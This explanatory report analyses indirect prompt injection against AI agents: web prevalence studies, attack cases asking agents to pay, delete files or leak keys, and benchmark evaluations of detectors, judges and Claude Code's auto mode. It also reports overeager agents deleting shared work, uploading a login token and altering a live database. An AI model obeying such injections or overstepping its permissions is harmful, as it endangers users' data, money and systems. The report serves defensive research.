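Khodayari and colleagues also made one of the largest counts of real injections. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The rest were 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million. At its stricter threshold, the shop's imaginary classifier would catch about 5 of those 8 pages and flag 5,000 harmless ones per million pages.

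Site operators had placed about four-fifths of the injections on their own sites, often to confuse or expose the programs that copy their content. The most common template is a request for the model to give random numbers. Across this snapshot and two smaller sources, the researchers counted 15,387 injections. Of these, 1,521 were meant to influence what AI systems say about a product, source or person, and only 13 were meant to steal data.

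Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after searching several snapshots of the same archive. Its researchers found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away, along with a few mostly crude injections aimed at stealing data or deleting files. The number in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or thousands.

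Some of Forcepoint's ten examples are more serious. Sewani found pages with instructions for agents to pay $5,000 through a payment link, delete files or hand over secret keys. Another page had a request for a poem about corn. Sewani sees identical wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling, but pranksters also copy from each other. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they found. None of the ten examples includes evidence that an agent obeyed.

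The clearest criminal case involves an online advertisement for military glasses. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a scam page with hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve the advert. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real AI reviewer.

Later reports suggest that criminals' interest is growing. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. Proofpoint found sellers on criminal forums offering tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections, from about $150 a month. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a planted file that Forever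 Security found on a customer's computer. The file contained instructions for coding agents to install malware and steal login tokens. Forever Security stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

So far, nobody has publicly documented large-scale harm from indirect injection. Proofpoint, which sells protection against such attacks, says that most reporting still comes from research and speculation rather than from attacks in the wild, because tricking people still works well enough. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* covers a review of AI security incidents disclosed in the third quarter of 2026. Two of its three main incidents involved agents that overstepped during their developers' own tests, and the third was malware that spread through software packages. That malware exploited the configuration files of AI coding assistants, so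 ordinary malware and injection are becoming harder to tell apart.

There is also less evidence about the places where the risk may be greatest. The web studies don't cover most social media or private inboxes, where the EchoLeak email would have arrived. A site can also hide an injection from everyone except the agents it wants to attack. Victims may have little to report even when an attack succeeds. An employee whose data had leaked through EchoLeak would probably have noticed only an image that failed to load.

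## Fifteen detectors tested on tool outputs

The EchoLeak email got past the classifier that Microsoft used to screen the text Copilot read. Many developers rely on the same kind of check, in which a small classifier reads each tool output before the agent does. It is the easiest defence to add, because neither the agent nor its model has to change. Developers usually choose a classifier by its score on a public benchmark, a standard collection of test cases. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors and two judges to see whether those scores predict how a classifier behaves inside an agent, and found that they were a poor guide.

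### What Prompt Guard 2 looks for

Meta's Prompt Guard 2, one of the fifteen, comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Meta fine-tuned both from small Microsoft models that score a text instead of writing a reply. According to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's documentation for the larger version, the training data combined harmless web text and prompts, public attack collections, injections Meta generated, and attacks from red-teaming of earlier versions. The classifier reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so software has to split longer texts into segments. The larger version takes about 92 milliseconds per segment on a data-centre chip, and the smaller one about 19.

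The first Prompt Guard also looked for any text that might lead a model to follow an instruction by accident. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, found that this caused too many false alarms because the classifier did not know what the user wanted. Tool outputs often contain instructions that an agent should follow. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, give the example of a message telling the agent to enter a code that has just arrived in the user's inbox.

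Prompt Guard 2 therefore flags a text only if it explicitly tries to override the model's earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to work. In the imaginary shop, it should flag a seller's page that tells AI assistants to disregard their rules, but it may well let through a page that only asks them to email the customer's address to the seller.

On Meta's private test set, this narrower classifier caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, while the first version caught 21.2%. Yet the first version's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, was a nearly perfect 0.987, compared with 0.998 for the new version. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use, so it can hide poor detection at strict ones. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025)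 had already argued for judging detectors at low false-positive rates, and Liu does the same.

### What happens to a flagged output

Chennabasappa and colleagues describe a travel-planning agent that opens a review site where an attacker has planted text. If Prompt Guard 2 flags the page, software drops it from the model's context and the agent continues without it. Other applications stop the task and ask a person.

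Either response can make an innocent user's task fail. If the shop's classifier wrongly flags the courier's page, the assistant can't find out whether the parcel is lost, and the customer doesn't get the refund. Liu therefore counts a task as blocked if the detector flags even one of its harmless outputs. This is slightly strict, since an agent might sometimes finish the task without the flagged output or find the same information elsewhere.

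### Replaying tasks without a model

To measure false alarms, a tester needs outputs that are certain to be harmless. Liu got them from AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) that simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Its 97 tasks include paying a bill and summarising a day's appointments, and it stores the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. A tester can also plant attacks in certain slots in the simulated data, such as the description of a calendar event.

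Liu's software ran the correct tool calls in order, with no language model and no planted attacks, and recorded 339 outputs, all harmless. Liu then planted an attack in every slot and ran the same calls again. Outputs that differed from their clean versions contained planted text and counted as injected, and the rest counted as harmless. In a task that reads a calendar and then sends an email, for example, the calendar output would change but the confirmation that the email was sent would not.

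Liu first tried labelling the outputs by searching them for the attack text. But AgentDojo breaks up long lines when it formats an output, so the search missed every output that carried one of the attacks and labelled it harmless. Detectors that flagged those outputs would have been counted as raising false alarms.

Replaying the calls takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can't show whether an agent would have obeyed an injection the detector missed. Liu's figures are therefore detection rates, not attack success rates.

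The second source, *τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench"), resembles the imaginary shop. It simulates customer service at an online retailer and an airline (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). A language model plays the customer, who might want to return a water bottle, and the benchmark stores the changes that the agent should make to the company's database. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 675 tasks and got 1,533 harmless outputs. Because τ-bench has no slots for attacks, Liu inserted attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent, into product names, which a marketplace seller would write. This produced 584 injected outputs.

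For comparison, Liu also used BIPIA, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023). Liu's version plants attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. Developers already use BIPIA to choose detectors. In 2025, Mozilla.ai compared nine detectors on BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that one of them, PIGuard, detects indirect injection effectively.

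### The rankings change, the false alarms do not

The table gives the results for eight of the fifteen detectors. The false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold. The detection columns use a threshold adjusted so that the detector flags 1% of the harmless items in that test.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
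|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (2025) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor (2026) | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
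| JasperLS (2023) | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA, where it caught 95.1% of injections, but it missed nearly all of those in AgentDojo. Results also differed between the two agent benchmarks. Prismor caught 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron did better on τ-bench than on AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs ranked first on both agent benchmarks, with almost no false alarms, but missed most of the BIPIA injections.

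The detectors' ranking by false alarms was much more stable across benchmarks than their ranking by detection rate. In roughly five out of six pairs of detectors, the one with fewer false alarms on AgentDojo also had fewer on τ-bench, based on Liu's rank correlation of 0.67. For detection rates, the order agreed in fewer than two out of three pairs between the agent benchmarks, and in about half between BIPIA and AgentDojo, as expected by chance.

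False-alarm rates on ordinary prose did not predict those on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues had added a ProtectAI classifier to an agent and found that it raised too many false alarms to be useful.

At its default setting, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs in the same test. It gave its top score, 1.00, to a banking tool's short message confirming a password change. To bring false alarms down to 1%, Liu had to raise the threshold above the scores of almost all such messages, and only 2.1% of the attacks scored higher.

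Simpler formatting removes some of these false alarms. When Liu deleted the field labels from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20% to 6.7% and its default detection rate hardly changed. At the strict threshold, however, PIGuard still caught only 3% of the AgentDojo injections with the simpler formatting. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source, and labelling the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

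### From false alarms to failed tasks

PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, or 100 of 339. The outputs came from 97 tasks, so an average task had about 3.5 of them. If each output had a 29.5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance that a task of average length lost at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.295)^3.5 ≈ 71%

PIGuard actually stopped 58 of the 97 tasks, or 59.8%. One likely reason is that false alarms come in clusters. A task that reads several similar bank records may set off the classifier on all of them, but the first alarm already stops the task, so the others don't add to the total.

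Uneven task lengths also lower the figure. If one task has a single output and another has six, the average is still 3.5. The short task then has a 29.5% chance of being stopped and the long one an 88% chance, which averages 59%. Differences in length could therefore account for much of the gap, though Liu does not report the length of each task.

The formula used for an attacker's repeated attempts in the EchoLeak case also gives the chance that a false positive stops an honest user's task. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 1% would stop about 3.5% of tasks with 3.5 outputs and about 39% of tasks with 50. An operator whose agents run for many steps needs a much lower rate than one whose agents look up a single order.

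### When almost every alarm is false

In Liu's AgentDojo test, 42% of the outputs contained an attack, but the share in real traffic is probably tiny. Suppose an operator screens a million tool outputs and one in 10,000 is injected, giving 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless outputs. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector wrongly flags 9,999 outputs. If it catches 82.2% of attacks, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo, it correctly flags 82, so only about one alarm in 120 is real.

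A better detection rate would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still raise 9,999 false alarms. Lowering the false-positive rate would help far more, as the next table shows for the same million outputs. The table assumes that detection stays at 82.2%, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold usually misses more attacks.

| False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
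|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 82 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 82 | 100 | 45% |

The one-in-10,000 share is an assumption, well above the 8 in a million that Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages. An attacker who targets a particular company could push the share far higher.

Shire and Kim (2026) measured the same effect in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained a classifier that scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines precision and detection rate. If one text in ten were an injection, 89% of its alarms would be real, but only 7% would be if one in 1,000 were.

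Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that read the record of an agent's whole session after it ends. One had an AUROC of 0.879 but would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one if 2% of sessions contained attacks. About 12% of its alarms would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only about 4% if they all resembled attacks. In the eleven earlier evaluations that the paper reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items, so none came close to the conditions a security team would face.

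Liu's samples are also too small to confirm the very low false-positive rates that operators need. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but a detector with an actual false-positive rate of almost 0.9% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. To be similarly confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms. An operator can collect that many from its own logs, where nearly every output is harmless, and Liu recommends testing detectors on the agent's own outputs.

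At a 1% false-positive rate, software that drops every flagged output would remove about 10,000 harmless ones from users' tasks. If the software sent flagged outputs to staff instead, they would read about 10,000 outputs to find 82 attacks. Passing flagged outputs to a slower, more accurate judge, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, would be cheaper.

### The form of the training text

According to Liu, the rankings change because each detector works on text that looks like its training data. Liu could search for exact copies to check this for only two of the fifteen detectors, because too little had been published about the others.

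PIGuard's training data contains 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, which are whole emails, tables and programming answers with and without attacks. BIPIA splits its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half in PIGuard's data and none from the test half, and used only the test half for the main results. PIGuard had therefore not memorised the test attacks, but the test was still very close to its training data because both halves came from the same generator and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of document.

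A second comparison tests whether having seen an attack's wording in training helps a detector catch it in a different kind of text. PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu hid all 62 in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had seen in training and 55.8% of those with attacks it had not. Having seen the wording did not help, but the unseen group had only nine attacks, so the comparison would not reveal a small benefit.

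Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs's training data and any of the benchmarks. The search would have missed paraphrases, so this shows only that the detector had not trained on exact copies. Its developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, the same form that AgentDojo and τ-bench use.

Shire and Kim found a similar pattern in false alarms. Their best classifier wrongly flagged 31% of real prompts on security-related topics, such as questions about how system prompts work. After they retrained it with 419 harmless prompts that resembled attacks, false alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on other prompts written in the same style but stayed at 31% on the real prompts. Adding more examples of the same style did not help.

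Results from Abbasi and colleagues are a reason to be careful with AgentDojo scores in particular. A simple word-counting classifier trained on AgentDojo separated hijacked runs from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the same method trained on a different benchmark did no better than chance. Five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of AgentDojo's successful attacks and in none of its harmless runs, so a detector can get a high score by recognising those phrases. Horizon-Labs caught 87.9% of Liu's second set of AgentDojo attacks, which used five other templates, but some of those were variants of the first set.

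The form of the training text doesn't explain every result. Sheltron's developers trained it on inputs from agents, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no training on tool outputs, yet it caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks. What Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect probably matters more than the form of its training text. AgentDojo's attacks are direct commands to the model, much like the explicit overrides that Meta chose to target, whereas many of BIPIA's are merely requests for something extra.

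That choice also helps explain why Prompt Guard 2's scores vary so much. It caught 97.5% of attacks in Meta's own test, 69.4% on AgentDojo, 10.4% on BIPIA and, at its default setting, 36.9% in the main test by Shire and Kim. In recorded AgentDojo runs, Chennabasappa and colleagues found that it cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5% while barely reducing the number of completed tasks. Adding a second detector that checks the agent's actions lowered the rate to 1.75%. They warn that those runs contained only one narrow class of attack.

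### Judges that know the user's request

The classifiers receive a tool output without the user request that led the agent to fetch it. Liu tested whether including the request would help by giving it, along with each output, to two general-purpose models used as judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each judge had to answer yes or no to whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for, and the probability of "yes" was the score.

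At a 1% false-positive rate, the Qwen judge caught 57.4% of injections on AgentDojo and 54.3% on τ-bench, while the Llama judge caught 55.3% and 78.3%. The Llama judge's training data ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo came out, so it can't have memorised AgentDojo's attacks. On AgentDojo, both judges did better than most of the small classifiers but worse than the best, and each check requires running a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Those models are small by the standards of late 2026, so stronger judges might do considerably better.

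The judges' detection rates varied with the attacker's goal. BIPIA includes attacks that change how the model answers the user's question, for example by making it write the answer backwards. The Qwen judge caught 1% of these, compared with 61% to 69% of the attacks involving code. Liu asked the judges about actions, which probably explains part of the difference, but tried only one wording of the question.

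Injections with instructions for an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest for almost every detector to catch. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them. The first Prompt Guard was next with 39%, and no other detector in that comparison caught more than 20%.

Such attacks can also harm the user by making an answer false or biased, though they sound less serious than a stolen address. In the shop, a seller's page might get the assistant to recommend the seller's own shoes whenever a customer asks for advice. A limit on tool calls would not stop this, because the assistant makes no unusual call. Khodayari and colleagues also found far more injections on the web that try to influence what AI systems say than injections that try to steal data.

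Giving the user's request to Sheltron, a small classifier, did not work. Sheltron can take the request as a separate, trusted input, although its documentation does not describe this use. With the request, its AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 20.1% to 9%, and its false alarm rate on harmless τ-bench outputs rose from 4.4% to 69.7%.

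### Why the detection rates are upper bounds

All the attacks in Liu's tests were fixed in advance. Adaptive attacks would lower the detection rates, so Liu treats the measured rates as upper bounds. The false-positive rates do not depend on the attacker. When Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, they similarly warned that it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. They wanted other researchers to add new attacks to the benchmark instead of treating the first set as the final test.

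The test also favours the detectors because Liu chose the 1% threshold using the same harmless outputs on which the detectors were then scored, whereas an operator has to choose it beforehand. On AgentDojo, those were the outputs that the planted text had not changed, so they were mostly confirmations and records with no place for an outsider's text.

Some detectors wrongly flag the harmless versions of the other outputs more often. Liu's counts imply that PIGuard, at its default threshold, wrongly flagged about 42% of the AgentDojo outputs that have such a slot, compared with 20% of the rest. Operators most need to screen emails and event descriptions written by strangers, so a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate in this test could give a higher rate in use.

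Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidy records, while real web pages and long documents are messier. Liu also chose where to plant the τ-bench attacks, and planting them elsewhere, such as in customer reviews, might have favoured other detectors. The study did not include commercial detectors that run only on their makers' servers.

Liu concludes that even the best detector is a filter to combine with defences that limit what the agent can do. Sheltron's developers likewise describe its output as a signal for other systems, and tell their customers that the application must still enforce permissions at the point where the agent acts.

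## Checking tool calls against the user's request

Two published toolkits, LlamaFirewall and OpenAI Guardrails, use a model to judge whether an agent's next action serves the user's request. Meta released LlamaFirewall in April 2025 and uses it in its own production systems. OpenAI Guardrails is a library for developers who build applications on language models.

Careful wording helps an attacker less when a judge compares tool calls with the user's request. A text classifier such as Prompt Guard 2 may let through a simple request on a seller's page for assistants to email the seller the customer's address. But if the customer only asked where a parcel was, sending that email doesn't help answer the question, so the judge can flag it without recognising the page as hostile.

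*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, sets three conditions for an action to count as aligned. It must serve the user's instruction rather than someone else's, have no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and plausibly contribute to the task. A clumsy or unsuccessful action can still meet all three.

The check has to cover each action as well as the session as a whole. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a user asking a cooking assistant for recipes. Recording sound in the kitchen might reveal some ingredients, and the session would still be about recipes, but the request doesn't authorise the recording.

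### What AlignmentCheck reads and decides

Meta described LlamaFirewall's judge, AlignmentCheck, as experimental at release. After each step the agent takes, a general-purpose model receives the user's request, a record of the agent's earlier steps and reasoning, and the latest action. The model describes what the agent is doing, reasons briefly about it, and gives a true-or-false verdict on whether the agent is pursuing an unintended goal.

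Chennabasappa and colleagues instruct the judge to flag an action that is unrelated to the request and has an effect. The judge should pass an action that is related but not directly aligned with the request, or one that is unrelated but has no effect, such as waiting. It should also pass an action when in doubt. In the shop, searching the help pages during a parcel enquiry would pass, but emailing the address to a stranger should not.

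The agent's reasoning is useful evidence because agents often state why they are acting, for example that they are following a website's instruction to transfer money. AlignmentCheck does not receive the tool outputs, so an injection in them cannot reach the judge directly. An agent can still repeat injected text in its reasoning, so Chennabasappa and colleagues also recommend scanning the judge's input with Prompt Guard 2, the small classifier that Liu tested.

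### Three scanners in one toolkit

Prompt Guard 2 scans text entering the agent, such as the poisoned review site in Meta's travel example. If it misses the injection and the agent starts to summarise the user's chat history for an outsider, AlignmentCheck should detect the change of goal and stop the agent before any data leaves.

The third part, CodeShield, covers agents that write programs. Suppose a coding agent copies a database query from a popular forum post, and the query has a security hole. The other two scanners have nothing to detect, because nobody has attacked the agent and it is doing what the user wanted. CodeShield compares the code with patterns of known weaknesses, rejects it and lets the agent try again. A quick scan of about 60 milliseconds settles roughly 90% of cases, and a fuller scan of about 300 milliseconds handles the rest. On hand-labelled code, 96% of CodeShield's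 flags were correct and it found 79% of the insecure code.

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the two injection defences on recordings of ten models attempting AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with and without attacks. Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's larger models, served as the judge.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
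| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck stopped far more attacks than the classifier, but it also stopped about one in ten of the tasks the agents would otherwise have completed. The classifier alone caught 57% of successful attacks, but only 39% of those that AlignmentCheck missed, so the two detectors tend to miss some of the same attacks.

The scoring is generous to the defence because it counted an attack as stopped if either scanner flagged the run at any point, even after the attacker had succeeded. In real use, the agent might already have sent the money by the time a scanner flagged the run.

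The judge needs to be a capable model. On Meta's own set of 600 scenarios, half of them harmless, Maverick detected over 83% of attacks with a 2.5% false-positive rate, while the smallest models raised too many false alarms to be practical. But a large model takes time. In one of the paper's examples, the judge took 0.9 seconds on one step and 1.5 seconds on the next. At that speed, it would add about 12 seconds to a ten-step task.

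### An outside test of AlignmentCheck

*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AlignmentCheck on an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 15.6% to 1.7%, close to Meta's result. The agent completed 75 of the 97 tasks, down from 78. The losses were mostly in banking, where it completed 12 of 16 tasks instead of 15. The average task took 14 seconds instead of 5 and used about twice as many tokens.

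AlignmentCheck did much worse on Agent Security Bench, where the attack success rate fell only from 31.0% to 13.8%. The attackers' tools in that benchmark resemble ones that the user might want. In one case, the user asked for a comparison of investment portfolios, and the hijacked agent tried to create an account. The judge classed this as not directly aligned with the task, but allowed it because an account might give access to the necessary data. Its instructions are to give the agent the benefit of the doubt, which partly explains the verdict. A stricter instruction would probably have blocked the account creation, but also more of the indirect steps that legitimate tasks need.

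A defence's results also depend on how it responds to a flagged call. Ji and colleagues tested Task Shield, which compares each call with the user's request and, if it flags one, sends the agent a correction instead of stopping it. Task Shield raised many false alarms, but the agent still completed 83.5% of tasks, slightly more than with no defence, and the attack success rate across three benchmarks fell to 0.4%. The agent used about 500,000 tokens per task with Task Shield, compared with 8,000 without a defence.

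These figures come from models that are now old. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of the selected existing attack cases worked on a recent model without a defence. Newly generated cases succeeded 17.5% of the time. A defence can't show a benefit on attacks that the model already resists, so a current test of either toolkit would need new attacks.

### OpenAI's two checkpoints

OpenAI Guardrails also uses a judge, but runs it twice for each tool call. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the judge checks that the proposed call fits the user's goal before the tool runs, and that the returned data fits the goal afterward. The examples below apply both checks to a customer's question about where a parcel is.

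| Checkpoint | Should pass | Should be blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call runs | Open the courier's page for this order | Email the customer's address to a stranger |
| After the tool returns | The parcel's status and delivery date | The same status with another customer's orders attached |

The judge sees up to ten turns of the conversation by default and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. The software acts on a flag if the score reaches the developer's threshold, which is 0.7 in OpenAI's example. By default, it rejects the call or the output, and the agent continues and explains the problem to the user. Developers can choose a stricter setting that halts the agent. Like AlignmentCheck, the judge should not flag a reasonable action just because a better one exists.

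Checking the data a tool returns, which AlignmentCheck does not attempt, can keep another customer's records out of the model's context. But the judge then has to read text that an attacker may have written, a risk that Meta tried to avoid.

### Why OpenAI's published accuracy fell to zero

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reported that the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 98.6% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The test used 1,000 conversations that OpenAI had generated. OpenAI then rewrote the judge's instructions and added runs from AgentDojo to the test, in a code change titled *Making evals multi-turn. Updating PI sys prompt*. In the current figures, the default model catches none of the attacks at the same false-positive rate, and GPT-5 catches 58%.

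The zero overstates the judge's weakness because the current test has only 97 harmless conversations, so a single false alarm puts the false-alarm rate above 1%. OpenAI's other figures imply that, at a looser threshold, the default model caught at least 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged about two harmless conversations. At least one of those two must have scored as high as any attack, so an operator could not raise the threshold enough to avoid flagging it without missing every attack.

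Two false alarms in 97 conversations is about 2%, although with so few conversations the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 7%. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so at 2% nearly every flag would be a false alarm. Rejecting only the flagged call and letting the agent continue would therefore be much less disruptive than halting the agent.

The default model took a median of 1.5 seconds per check, and 5% of its checks took longer than 2.6 seconds. GPT-5 took a median of 4 seconds. Because the judge runs before and after every tool call, a task with five calls would wait about 15 seconds for the default model. OpenAI has since let developers skip the judge's written explanation, which cuts the median delay by 40% on average.

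Checks that ignore the user's request are far faster. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that compares the contents of each call with fixed patterns and the operator's rules. The firewall added a median of 8.3 milliseconds and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. It can catch a command that deletes a database, but an ordinary refund to the wrong person matches no attack pattern.

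### A vague request

The customer who wrote "please sort out my late orders" lost a birthday present when the assistant cancelled all four. Both judges would probably allow this, because the cancellations relate to the request and nobody but the customer prompted them. In the terms of *When Actions Go Off-Task*, the assistant served the user's instruction and plausibly advanced the task, but its action had an undesired consequence. A judge can't recognise that consequence unless it knows which order was the present.

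Stricter systems ask the user to approve tool calls that the request doesn't clearly authorise. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) cites a test of PAuth, which derives specific permissions from the request. PAuth authorised all 100 tasks without asking the user when the requests had enough detail, but 29 needed the user's approval when the requests kept their original wording. Asking a customer before cancelling four orders seems worth the interruption.

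### An instruction the user wants followed

A seller's returns page may tell buyers to email the order number to a warehouse. If a customer has asked the assistant to return shoes according to the seller's instructions, the assistant should send that email.

AlignmentCheck would probably allow the email because it is related to the return. But its judge isn't given the page, so if a dishonest seller also demanded the customer's full order history, the judge would have only the agent's explanation for sending it and might allow that too. OpenAI's judge is given the page, but it then has to determine which of the page's steps the customer meant to accept.

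A firm rule would not solve this. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) quotes one from another defence, AIRGuard: "untrusted resources may inform reasoning, but they must not authorize side effects". Applied literally, this rule would stop the return. The shop could instead let the assistant email only registered sellers and include only the order in question. That would limit the harm without any need to interpret the page.

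Some agents receive the user's request through a tool. Chennabasappa and colleagues give an example in which a shopping order arrives through a messaging tool. A product search then returns a planted line, written as if by the user, asking the agent to start over and list some saved flats, and the agent concludes that the user has changed their mind. Judges built on six Llama models all flagged the agent's next action, although the smallest gave the wrong reason, objecting to the product search. But real users do change their minds, and a judge that compares every action with the original message could mistake a new request for a hijacking.

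Limiting the agent's tools at the outset has a similar weakness. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo, tested a defence that chooses the agent's tools based on the initial request. The defence had preserved most of the agent's usefulness on AgentDojo, but it blocked too much on the new tasks.

### A false answer with no odd action

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. Suppose a seller's page falsely claims that a rival's shoes have been recalled. A customer asks the assistant to order a good pair of running shoes, and it orders the seller's pair instead of the rival's because of the claim. The customer asked for an order, so the purchase passes a check on the action.

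*Standing, Not Truth* analyses the same problem in agents that choose software to install. A false statement about a competitor contains no command for a detector to find, and the resulting installation still serves the user's goal. The agent has reasoned correctly from a false premise, so catching this would require checking the claim or at least who made it. The shop could stop the assistant from relying on one seller's page for facts about another seller's goods. That would block the invented recall, but also a true warning that only a competitor had published.

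## Approving or blocking tool calls in Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a programmer's computer, where it can use their files, passwords and access to company systems. It originally asked for permission before changing a file or running a command. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, which has a classifier approve or block these actions instead of the user. Like the judges in LlamaFirewall and OpenAI Guardrails, the classifier compares a proposed action with the user's request. But it receives neither the agent's reasoning nor the tool outputs, and it interprets the request more strictly than those judges do.

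### Approval fatigue

When Anthropic announced auto mode, users were approving 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People who see many prompts stop paying attention to each one, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. But most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they did read some requests closely.

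Many users had gone further and switched the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them, which users can turn on with the startup option "--dangerously-skip-permissions". By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. Many of these rules covered any command that runs a program in Python or a similar language. Such a rule allows nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can.

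Agents can cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that deleted shared work after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to alter a live database. All three agents were overeager, and Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for this problem and for honest mistakes.

### Which actions the classifier examines

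A classifier call takes time and money, so auto mode reserves it for actions that could do real damage.

| Kind of action | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching, or an action the user has specifically allowed | Open a source file | Runs at once |
| Changing files inside the project folder | Rewrite a function | Runs at once |
| Everything else | Run a shell command, fetch a web page, start another agent | Goes to the classifier |

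Changes inside the project skip the classifier because programmers normally keep a project under version control, using software, usually Git, that records earlier versions of every file so the user can review a change and undo it. Auto mode suspends the user's broadest rules, such as one that allows all Python programs, because otherwise the commands most capable of damage would never reach the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

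A separate detector, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans tool outputs before the agent reads them. If a web page or file looks like an injection attempt, the probe adds a warning that tells the agent to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request. The agent still gets the content, so a false alarm does much less harm than it would in a system that deletes flagged outputs. However, the warning only works if the agent heeds it.

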